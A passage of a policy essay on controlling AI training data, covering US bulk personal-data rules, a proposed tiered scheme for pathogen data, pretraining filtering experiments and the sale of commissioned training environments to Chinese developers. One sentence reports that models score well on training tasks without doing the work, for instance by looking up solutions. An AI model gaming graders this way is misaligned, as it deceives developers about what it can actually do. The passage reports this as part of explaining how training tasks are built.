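The penalties for breaking these rules can be large. In 2021 the aerospace company Honeywell agreed to pay $13 million over engineering drawings it had sent to Canada, Ireland, Mexico, China and Taiwan without permission. Some showed parts for the F-35 and other military aircraft. Honeywell had itself reported the exports to the State Department.

In 2024 Boeing agreed to pay $51 million to settle 199 alleged violations of export-control law. Among other things, employees at its sites in China had downloaded controlled technical data from a company library. Boeing had reported the violations voluntarily. The State Department suspended $24 million of the penalty on condition that Boeing spend it on better compliance.

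Individuals can go to prison for violating export controls. John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project that used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of drones. He let Chinese and Iranian graduate students see technical data from the project and took some of it on a trip to China. The university's export-control officer had warned him that the rules applied. A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

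None of these cases concerned AI training data. They became known because the companies reported themselves or because a university employed someone to look for such problems, so they are little evidence of how often less scrupulous exporters break the rules undetected. The Boeing case is the closest to a theft of training data, because the violation was that employees downloaded files from a central store. A company that logs downloads can discover this, but the log won't show whether someone then copied the files to a private drive and passed them on.

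## How do the United States limits on bulk personal and genomic data work?

Export-control law restricts datasets because of what they would help someone build, but since April 2025 the United States has also restricted some because of the people they describe. In February 2024, President Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which declared hostile governments' access to Americans' bulk personal data a threat to national security. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The Justice Department implemented the order through its Data Security Program, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025).

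The program limits the data Americans may sell or show to six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern* still listed these six in July 2026.

### What counts as bulk data

Most of the program applies only to data on more than a certain number of Americans. The threshold depends on the kind of data.

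| Kind of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes, or parts of them | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as surveys of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face and iris scans | 1,000 people |
| Locations accurate to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

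If a collection mixes several kinds of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Anonymised and encrypted records count towards the threshold, so removing names doesn't avoid it. The count covers all data passed between the same two parties in the previous 12 months, so splitting a sale into small batches doesn't avoid it either.

Two kinds of "government-related data" have no threshold: precise location data from listed government sites, and personal data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government staff, including soldiers. The way a broker advertises records can therefore make them subject to the program.

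Officials can apply most of these tests by counting, which is much easier than deciding, as export-control law requires, whether labelled photographs of tanks are "peculiarly responsible" for a weapon's performance.

### Prohibited and restricted deals

The program bans data brokerage with a country of concern or a "covered person". Brokerage means selling or licensing data, or making a similar commercial deal, when the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people it describes. In one of the rule's examples, a self-driving car company sells its cars' location data to a parent company in a country of concern, to help develop AI.

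Vendor, employment and investment agreements are restricted rather than banned, so a company may give a covered person access to bulk data if it meets security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An American bank that meets them could hire a data scientist living in China to work with customers' financial records. A DNA-testing company could not hire that person to work with bulk genomes, even encrypted ones, because the ban on genomic and other molecular data applies to all these agreements. The ban also covers blood and tissue samples that could be used to derive such data.

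A company that makes restricted deals must log the types and volume of data, the other party's identity and ownership, the intended use and the method of transfer. A responsible employee must certify the compliance policy every year. An independent auditor must examine the past year's deals and the security measures. The company must keep the records and audit reports for ten years.

Covered persons include companies based in a country of concern, foreign companies at least half owned by covered persons or by such a country's government, and foreigners who live in such a country or work for its government or for any of these companies. The attorney general can add others by name. Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Chinese citizen in the United States is normally treated as a U.S. person under these limits, although the deemed-export rule may treat the same person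 as a foreign recipient.

### Selling faces and genomes to an AI developer

Suppose an American broker holds face scans from office entry systems and genomes from a bankrupt DNA-testing company. A developer in Singapore wants the scans to train face-recognition software and the genomes to train a model that predicts disease. The developer buys scans of 600 Americans in March, scans of 500 others in September, and 120 genomes in October.

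The March sale alone is below the threshold of 1,000. The September sale brings the total to 1,100, which makes the data bulk. The genomes exceed their threshold of 100 on their own.

The broker also has to know who owns the developer. Two holding companies own 20% and 30% of it, and both belong entirely to a third foreign company, half of which belongs to an investor living in China. The investor's economic share of the developer is only

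50% × (20% + 30%) = 25%.

But the rule does not multiply the shares this way. The third company is a covered person because a covered person owns half of it. The two holding companies are covered because the third company owns them. Together they hold 50% of the developer, so the developer is covered too, and the September and October sales are illegal if the broker knew or reasonably should have known these facts.

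If one holding company sold 1% of the developer to a Canadian fund, the developer would no longer be a covered person because of its ownership. The broker could then sell it the data if the contract banned resale to countries of concern and covered persons. The broker would have to report any known or suspected breach of that ban within 14 days. An American subsidiary of a Chinese company could also buy the data, because it counts as an American company unless the attorney general has designated it a covered person. The subsidiary would break the law if it sold the data to its parent, as would a broker that used the subsidiary to get around the ban.

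The rule would cover ordinary photographs less clearly than scans. Its definition of biometric identifiers includes facial images enrolled in a biometric system and the templates the system creates from them, so photographs that nobody has processed in this way may fall outside it. Photographs lawfully available on open websites are exempt in any case. But if a company turns such photographs into face scans, the scans can be covered, according to another of the rule's examples.

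An investigator could reconstruct the sale without ever testing the developer's models:

1. A tip might come from another broker, since Americans who turn down a prohibited offer to buy data must report it within 14 days. It might also come from an employee. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, points out that an existing law offers whistleblowers rewards of 10% to 30% for reporting violations of IEEPA.
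2. The Justice Department can demand the contract, invoices and transfer records, and can question witnesses under oath.
3. The investigator counts the people in the delivered files and adds up the deliveries over 12 months.
4. Company registers show who owned the developer, and the broker's emails may show what the broker knew.

A dishonest broker might delete the files and falsify the contract, but the payment would still appear in a bank's records, and the buyer's emails might survive on someone else's server.

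In January 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. If the developer paid $2 million for the genomes, the broker could owe $4 million. Wilful violators also face a fine of up to $1 million and, if they are individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The number of firms to supervise is manageable, whereas nobody could list everyone who holds a copy of C4. The department estimated that 1,400 small and medium-sized firms and 100 large ones would keep records of restricted deals, at a cost of about $960 a year for each smaller firm and $225,000 for each large one.

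### The first twenty months

The program took effect on 8 April 2025. TechTarget reported that the Justice Department said it would "not prioritize civil enforcement actions" for the first three months. The auditing and compliance duties began on 6 October 2025, and in August 2026 White & Case (2026) described the rule as fully effective. An amendment the department made in April 2025 only corrected a cross-reference. Farmer and Andres (2025) reported in *Early Lawsuits Highlight Risks to Companies Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule* that the first lawsuits connected with the rule had appeared by November 2025. The full rule has been in force for only 14 months, so its design is still a better guide to its strengths than its record.

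### What the program leaves out

The program regulates commerce, so it does little to prevent theft. Contracts and know-your-customer checks would not have stopped the hack of the credit bureau Equifax, for which American prosecutors charged four members of China's military in 2020. The hackers stole data on about 145 million people.

It also leaves out unpaid exchanges between researchers. An American scientist may exchange bulk genomic data with a co-author in China if no money or other benefit changes hands. But if a Chinese university pays for the study and requires the scientist to hand over the data, the exchange counts as brokerage and is prohibited.

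Published data is also exempt. The 1000 Genomes Project, an international study, has published online the genomes of about 2,500 people, including volunteers from Utah, Texas and California. A foreign developer can download them without going through a broker.

The most important exclusion for AI is data that "does not relate to an individual", including trade secrets. Radar recordings, chemistry measurements and programming exercises all fall outside the program, however valuable they are for training. Information about a pathogen in a human genetic sample also falls outside it. Dagher wants a new executive order to extend the program to commissioned training data.

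Congress also limited IEEPA in 1988 through the Berman Amendment, which bars a president from using the act to regulate trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and photographs. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this provision when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

The Justice Department's rule deals with the problem by defining informational materials narrowly, as expressive works, and excluding data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". A genome fits that exclusion well. The exclusion is harder to apply to a collection of portraits, because the amendment names photographs without requiring them to be expressive. Courts have also been less willing to defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws since a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

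The department has a stronger legal case for restricting data made to order. The rule does not protect material that is unfinished when the parties make their deal, so a broker who compiles a dataset to a buyer's specifications, or links several existing databases for a customer, cannot rely on the Berman Amendment.

### The National Institutes of Health

Deals made as part of federally funded work are also exempt. A hospital with a federal grant for genomic research could hire a laboratory in China for that research and give it genomes in bulk. Without the grant, the contract would be illegal. The agency funding the research therefore has to set its own limits.

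On 4 April 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access repositories. These include dbGaP, a large store of genetic and health data from research volunteers. Scientists elsewhere must describe their project and obtain approval before downloading data. Since January 2025, newly approved users of the genomic data have also had to declare that their systems meet a federal security standard.

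NIH can enforce this more directly than the Justice Department can police brokers, because it holds the data, knows each approved user, and can refuse further downloads without proving an offence in court. It has much less power over copies that laboratories in those countries had already made, or over an approved user elsewhere who passes the files on.

### Personal data already inside AI models

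Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that guarding separate datasets is not enough because commercial AI models already contain personal data of military value. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. They are concerned with intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets. Data that companies collect for advertising or search can also help an army find people, and developers scrape such data from the web or buy it from brokers to train general-purpose models.

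An adversary could query a model trained on the restricted data instead of buying the dataset. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which outsiders recovered training data from a model's outputs, and they add that trying to make models "unlearn" personal records can expose those records to new attacks. Executive Order 14117 restricted transfers of data but not of models trained on it, so they want policymakers to consider extending the limits to models and removing personal data from training sets.

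The final rule, issued three months later, partly addresses the point about models. In one of its examples, an American subsidiary trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent in a country of concern. If the subsidiary knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reveal the records when prompted, the sale is prohibited data brokerage. But a developer who gives a model away isn't selling anything, and a model that draws useful conclusions about people without reproducing their records may not give access to the data.

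Extracting useful records from a model is also harder than the objection implies. In a study that Khlaaf and colleagues cite, Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, using captions from the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data, and recovered about 100 near-copies. The membership tests by Hayes and colleagues, described earlier, did little better than guessing for most documents that a model had been trained on once. An intelligence service that wanted the movements of 1,000 particular phones would learn far more from a location broker, whose records are complete, searchable and recent.

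The examples in *Mind the Gap* mostly show what software can do with personal data from elsewhere. Khlaaf and colleagues discuss Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel's military has used to select or track targets in Gaza, but acknowledge that these are not general-purpose models. In another case, someone connected Meta's smart glasses to a face-recognition service that found web pages about strangers. A language model then quickly read those pages and inferred the strangers' names and jobs from them.

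The objection is therefore strongest for names, faces and biographies that are already online, where the program's exemption for public data leaves a gap anyway. It is much weaker for genomes, medical files and location histories, because most of these have never been on the open web and a general-purpose model is unlikely to reproduce them in bulk. Location histories go out of date, so a ban on new sales still has value after old ones have leaked. A leaked set of genomes, however, will remain useful for decades because genomes barely change.

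## Would restricting pathogen data limit what AI can do?

The American limits on bulk personal data do not cover information about pathogens. In February 2026, researchers in law, biology and AI proposed a separate control for this information. They published a short version of the proposal in *Science* as "Biological data governance in an age of AI". *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme in more detail.

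The scheme mainly targets models that learn from DNA or proteins, much as a language model learns from text. Such a model can predict what a mutation will do or propose a new sequence. This helps people develop vaccines and medicines, but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that the researchers endorsed this framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues claim only that they supported data controls in general.

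In *Bioinfohazards*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the framework, explained why it targets data. Academics who build biological models usually give them away, and Pannu thinks trying to restrict access to them would be unworkable. Data on how viruses behave is expensive to produce and requires a laboratory and expert staff, so fewer people would have to comply with restrictions on it.

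### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The framework depends on distinguishing sequence data from functional data. Sequence data gives the order of the units in a genome or protein. Functional data records what a virus or one of its proteins does, such as how tightly it binds to a human cell. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data adds the most to dangerous abilities, because a virus's behaviour in a living body is hard to predict from its genome alone.

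The five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) classify data by what an AI system could learn from it. Each level keeps most of the safeguards of the one below and adds more.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, such as a registered account | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, limits on how much a user can download |
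| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics choose hosts, cross between species, survive outside the body or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden watermarks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use | A secure research environment, where users bring their code to the data |
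| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, detailed provenance records |

If a laboratory sequenced the genomes of a virus that infects people, the genomes alone would be BDL-1. Adding measurements of how well each variant escapes antibodies would make the combined dataset BDL-3. It would be BDL-4 if the virus also belonged to a family that could cause a pandemic and the measurements covered variants that outperform the natural strains.

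Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0, and that the two highest levels would affect at most a few dozen laboratories. Nobody keeps a comprehensive record of such datasets, and outsiders know particularly little about what private companies produce, so there are no figures to check these guesses against.

Bloomfield and colleagues' definitions of levels 1 to 4 are not yet precise enough for a law. They criticise existing American policy on hazardous research because it requires scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, and different people will answer differently. But their definitions use the same phrase about what data will enable an AI system to learn. They recognise the problem, describe the levels as hypotheses to be tested, and want an expert body to replace them with rules that name virus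 families, types of measurement and quantities of data. In an interview with Lawfare, Bloomfield also discussed the difficulty of classifying data by the abilities it gives a model instead of by pathogen.

That body would be an independent Pathogen Data Board, created by Congress and staffed by experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification within a guaranteed time, and the Board would handle the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent tribunal.

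The deadlines and appeals are a response to complaints about the NIH, whose committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data. The rules would also cover companies, whereas much American biosafety policy applies only to institutions that accept government grants.

The framework covers only newly created data, so genomes and measurements already in public databases would stay there. This avoids the futile task of recalling copies, and scientists would know the rules before starting an experiment. It also limits how much the framework can achieve, particularly at BDL-1, where much of the data is already public.

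### What Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

Restricting pathogen data is worthwhile only if a model that lacks the data also lacks the corresponding ability. A large model might instead fill the gap from related data. Two leading biological models provide some evidence, because their developers left viruses out of the training data before releasing them to the public.

Evo 2, a model of DNA, learned from about nine trillion base pairs from all domains of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2 then predicted poorly how mutations affect human viruses. Pannu, who worked on the project, told The Cognitive Revolution that its performance on such tasks was "effectively random".

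Evo 2's developers did not train a second version with the missing genomes, so nobody knows how well it would have done with them. Human viruses might be hard for this kind of model even with that data. ESM3's developers did make the comparison, training one version of their protein model on all their chosen data and another without a large set of viral proteins. The second version was substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and only slightly worse on other proteins.

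In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere reported a more systematic experiment in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They trained versions of ESM-2, an older protein model, with between eight million and three billion weights. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data with viral proteins removed.

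In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. The researchers compared each ranking with laboratory results using a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124. The drop was 0.068 in the model with 650 million weights, and too small to distinguish from chance in smaller models. The correlation for other proteins hardly changed.

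Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the viral score by 0.196 when the training data included viruses, but by 0.071 when it didn't. For other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. Up to three billion weights, a bigger model's general learning about proteins did not make up for the missing viral data.

The average loss varied widely between virus families, however. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. ESM-2 is weak on viral proteins compared with other models, so it had less ability to lose. The researchers also trained each model only once, and their tests measure knowledge of viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

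Even if developers leave pathogen data out of a downloadable model's training, users can later restore at least part of the missing ability by training the model on published data. Maiwald and colleagues therefore conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

These experiments mostly withheld sequences, which belong to BDL-1, so they support the lowest restricted level much better than the highest ones. Bloomfield and colleagues' central assumption concerns functional data, and they acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If future models can learn enough from sequences, restricting laboratory measurements will achieve less than Bloomfield and colleagues expect, and the levels will need revision. Researchers could test this by training the same model, under suitable security, with and without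 the kinds of functional data that the framework would restrict.

### Filtering hazardous topics out of web text

Chatbots learn about biology from ordinary text, including papers, textbooks and web pages. In August 2025, two research teams reported the effects of removing hazardous topics from that text before training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The team came from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. Their filter worked in two stages:

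1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Software then searched the corpus for documents containing at least two of the terms. More than 91% of documents passed and needed no further check.
2. A classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and decided which to remove.

The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and deleted every document the keyword search had flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. Much of the deleted text was probably harmless.

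WMDP-Bio, the usual test in this area, consists of multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model had to judge each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options.

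With the stricter filter, the score on the first test fell from 43.0% to 35.4%. On the second it fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about what guessing would give. The average score on four general tests, covering academic subjects, reading and common sense, fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

The two-stage filter gave similar results on hazardous biology (35.3% and 25.7%), while the general average rose slightly to 57.4%. Building and running the filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The filtering itself took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, a trivial expense for a large developer.

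Anthropic's experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. They describe the model as medium-sized but do not give its exact size. Filtering lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Scores on tests of harmless knowledge, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly.

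These falls look small until one subtracts the 25% that guessing would earn. Anthropic's filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. The same calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter on their first test gives 42%. In both cases, more than half of the measured advantage survived. The result on O'Brien and colleagues' second test suggests that part of this was skill at eliminating wrong answers, but it would be too optimistic to say that either filter removed the subject completely.

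Chen and colleagues also found that a filter that does well on test documents can fail on real training data. They tried six ways of spotting hazardous documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model, was the most accurate on their test documents when given detailed instructions. Running it on the whole corpus was too expensive, so they scanned everything with a much smaller model and tried using Claude as a second check. Models trained on the doubly checked data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. A possible reason is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written the test documents, which may have differed from real web pages. The small model worked better alone, so they used it for their main result.

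Both experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, but there is some evidence that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of the training data for models of widely varying sizes, deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents. With filtering, their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount of medicine. Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend for viral proteins. Medicine is a large and distinct subject, though. Anthropic, writing about GRAM, a newer method of restricting access to dangerous abilities, warns that some of these abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

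A filtered model can also use information it did not learn in training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered hazardous questions well. A chatbot with a search engine could likewise look up whatever is online. Restricting the data itself could keep new measurements out of search engines as well as training corpora, whereas a developer's filter only removes them from the training corpus.

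### Can anyone pick out the dangerous data?

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, rejected the idea of withholding selected biological data from AI. They explained that it is hard to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. Nobody can therefore identify in advance a few data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting, say, what makes a virus more virulent, but still let it confirm that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. Developers would have to remove large amounts of data, which would hold back research.

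Experiments since then support part of this. Evo 2's developers removed a whole class of viruses, and O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed about a twelfth of their documents. No developer has removed only a handful of dangerous data points.

The restricted data can be a fairly small share of the training set. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data of a model with 650 million weights, which deleted 4.8% of the entries. Removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans deleted 0.11%, yet did about 63% as much damage to the model's predictions of viral proteins. The effect of this narrower filter also stayed largely within the virus families removed. Filtering by broad categories defined before training was enough to weaken the model in one field without weakening it in others.

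The National Academies' example is harder to address because both of its predictions fall within virology. A model without virus data will probably be worse at designing both vaccines and pathogens. None of these experiments preserved the ability to design vaccines while removing the ability to design pathogens, and the test scores do not measure the two separately.

Bloomfield and colleagues would reduce this loss by letting approved scientists train on the restricted data. An official would decide who may use the dataset and for what, without having to find the harmful data points in it. Vaccine researchers could then keep the benefit, though with delays and paperwork, but open models would not have it. The National Academies' analysis gives some support to controlling access. According to *From capability uplift to capability governance*, they treat the availability of data as a leading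 indicator of what AI will be able to do. If so, making the relevant data less available should slow progress on both the harmful and the helpful abilities that depend on it.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

A delay in sharing virus data could lead to more deaths during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, describes a scenario in which the framework was in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were measuring how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing their vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

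Many of those measurements would have been BDL-3 or BDL-4. The framework calls for governments to lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how serious this one would be. A committee that might not yet have met would have had to decide while the virus was spreading. The essay is sympathetic to the framework and asks for an exception that can take effect without lengthy deliberation.

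Some kinds of data are more dangerous than others. The genome would have been BDL-1, so a vaccine designer would have needed little more than an account to use it. Pannu recalls that designing the vaccine on a computer was very fast, and that clinical trials, regulatory approval and distribution took far longer. Waiting a few days for access would have made little difference to a process that lasted most of a year.

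But the designers could work so quickly because earlier research on the first SARS virus had shown that the spike protein was the part to target. If the framework had existed then, some of that research might have been behind BDL-3 controls for years. Approved virologists could have used it, but a company that had never worked on coronaviruses might have had to apply for access during an emergency. Approving such companies in advance would help, and so would automatically lifting restrictions when health authorities report an unfamiliar human virus.

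An automatic exception has the drawback that it cannot be undone, because data that laboratories publish during an outbreak will remain available after it ends. Every serious outbreak would therefore add to the public data on viruses known to spread among people. That may well be the right choice, since an actual epidemic is more urgent than a possible misuse, but the framework would then give the most protection to data on viruses that have not yet caused an epidemic.

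### What is already public

If enough dangerous data is already online, restricting new data may make little difference. Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the data relevant to protein models like theirs is in the public domain. Pannu told Axios that even when a careful developer leaves out virus data, others can later train the model on data from the web.

The framework's supporters expect new data to become more valuable than old. Pannu says existing biological datasets are messy because different people collected them in different ways. Automated laboratories could test thousands of variants systematically and record the results consistently, which would make the data much better for training. A rule adopted before such laboratories become common would cover most of the data they produce, but one adopted ten years later would come after much of it had already spread, as a rule on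 web text would today.

Expert data is also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though their creators chose fairly harmless material. Hazardous collections would presumably require scarcer expertise, and functional data would also require experiments.

The framework also has a more modest aim than most export controls. Pannu thinks governments have little use for a pandemic virus as a weapon, because they could not keep it from spreading to their own people. The main concern is small groups and individuals, whom even minor obstacles might stop. Many databases currently let anonymous users download everything. Requiring a name and a reason could deter an amateur and would leave a record for investigators, though it would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

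That argument works only if the data is not freely available elsewhere. A public database in one country could include data that another restricts, so Bloomfield and colleagues say that every nation with significant biological laboratories will eventually need similar rules. Pannu hopes that China and the United States will see a shared interest in preventing pandemics. Even without a treaty, restrictions in one country would delay the spread of measurements that only its laboratories could make, though perhaps not for as long as those laboratories expect.

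### From proposal to policy

The clearest practical step so far is that the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 chose for themselves which data to leave out of training. Pannu complains that they had to guess, because no expert body had said which data matters most. Other developers remain free to train on the data they left out.

Someone would have to turn the framework into rules before it could be officially adopted. In March 2026, Pannu described it as a new idea that policymakers might take up. In October, Maiwald and colleagues still described such measures as proposed. The British government's AI Security Institute contributed to their study and to *Deep Ignorance*, so at least one government is funding research on whether such measures work.

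Several related proposals appeared in 2026. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo published by the research consortium EBRC, Judd (2026) proposes managed access to American biological data, including pathogen data. The proposal is meant at least as much to help researchers combine scattered datasets as to improve security. *From prompts to genomes* describes a consensus white paper that proposes combining controls on sensitive training data with safety tests of models and screening of synthetic DNA orders. The biosecurity organisation NTI|bio has proposed four risk levels for biological AI tools, with stricter checks on users at higher levels, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026).

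The same article, by a University of Virginia academic, points out that universities reward scientists for releasing software and models openly and give little credit for controlled releases. Scientists who voluntarily restricted their data might face a similar disadvantage. American policy also favours giving AI more scientific data. The National Academies recommended that the government fund more public biological datasets for AI, and the White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on huge scientific collections.

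If Congress does not act, Bloomfield and colleagues want the NIH to write the first rules. The agency could make them a condition of its grants, as it did with early rules on genetic engineering. It already decides who may download human genetic data, so it would not need to invent a procedure. But grant conditions would not bind companies that pay for their own experiments, and the government knows least about what data those companies have.

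## Can the trade in commissioned training data be controlled?

A government can find a company that sells training data more easily than a laboratory that keeps its measurements private, because the company has customers, contractors and invoices. Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, argued in September 2026 that the United States should use this advantage to stop American data vendors from supplying Chinese AI developers. Hardly any laws restricted those sales at the time.

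### What the vendors sell

Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI are among the best-known vendors of commissioned training data. The industry once relied mainly on large crowds of less skilled workers. According to Mercor's account in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the market began to shift around 2024 towards teams of software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers.

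The simplest product is the expert demonstration. A lawyer, for example, writes out good advice to a client, and the developer trains a model to imitate it. A graded task consists of an instruction for the model to carry out and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. A simulated workplace, which the industry calls an environment, is the software in which the model attempts these tasks.

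Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at vendors and AI developers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. In one example they give, a model works in a copy of Excel. It receives raw data and has to produce a table of revenue by region, which a grader compares with a correct one. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones.

Good tasks are hard to make. Models find ways to score well without doing the work, for instance by looking up the solution, so vendors have to revise their graders many times. A model also learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves, so developers keep needing new tasks. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

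Little information about this market is public. The prices below come from those interviews and from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The estimate of a developer's total spending comes from *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

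| Item | Price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One graded task | $200 to $2,000 | Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| A copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack, the office messaging service | About $300,000 | One of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the normal price | Two founders of vendors, in the same interviews |
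| A leading developer's yearly spending on data vendors | About $1 billion | Hovde |

Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies have more than 75% of the market. Kourabi and Patel found more than 35 companies selling environments, but nearly all were young firms with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. A regulator could therefore cover most of the trade by value with a handful of audits, though a forbidden sale by one of the small firms would be easier to miss.

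### Tracing the sales to China

Dagher says the top six Chinese developers spend over $500 million a year with American data companies. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces the figure to a Forbes report of 5 August 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes put the figure at about $500 million and got it from two entrepreneurs, who said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate is therefore second-hand, and it covers all kinds of data labelling, with no separate amount for environments.

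Another often-repeated claim is that Surge sells environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers. Dagher quotes SemiAnalysis as stating this as fact, but Kourabi and Patel wrote there only that they "think" it does. They also "believe" that these environments did much to improve the two companies' models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

The evidence for some other vendors is more specific. Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers and that AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. On 11 November, the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to work for Chinese developers. It had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied by company, and the list does not show that all nine sold environments.

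Some of the demand is for data on sensitive subjects. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. But ChinaTalk did not establish that any reported sale involved cybersecurity or biology.

Mercor reports that it trained a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, on 1,928 tasks written by its specialists. The model's first-attempt success rate on 480 other tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would have cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million. Mercor was advertising its own product, and its guide does not mention a purchase by Alibaba. Even so, the result suggests that a fairly small order can noticeably improve a model at one kind of work.

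### Dagher's proposal

Dagher wants the president to sign an executive order declaring the supply of AI development services to countries of concern a national security emergency. The Justice Department would then extend its Data Security Program, which currently covers personal data, with a new rule:

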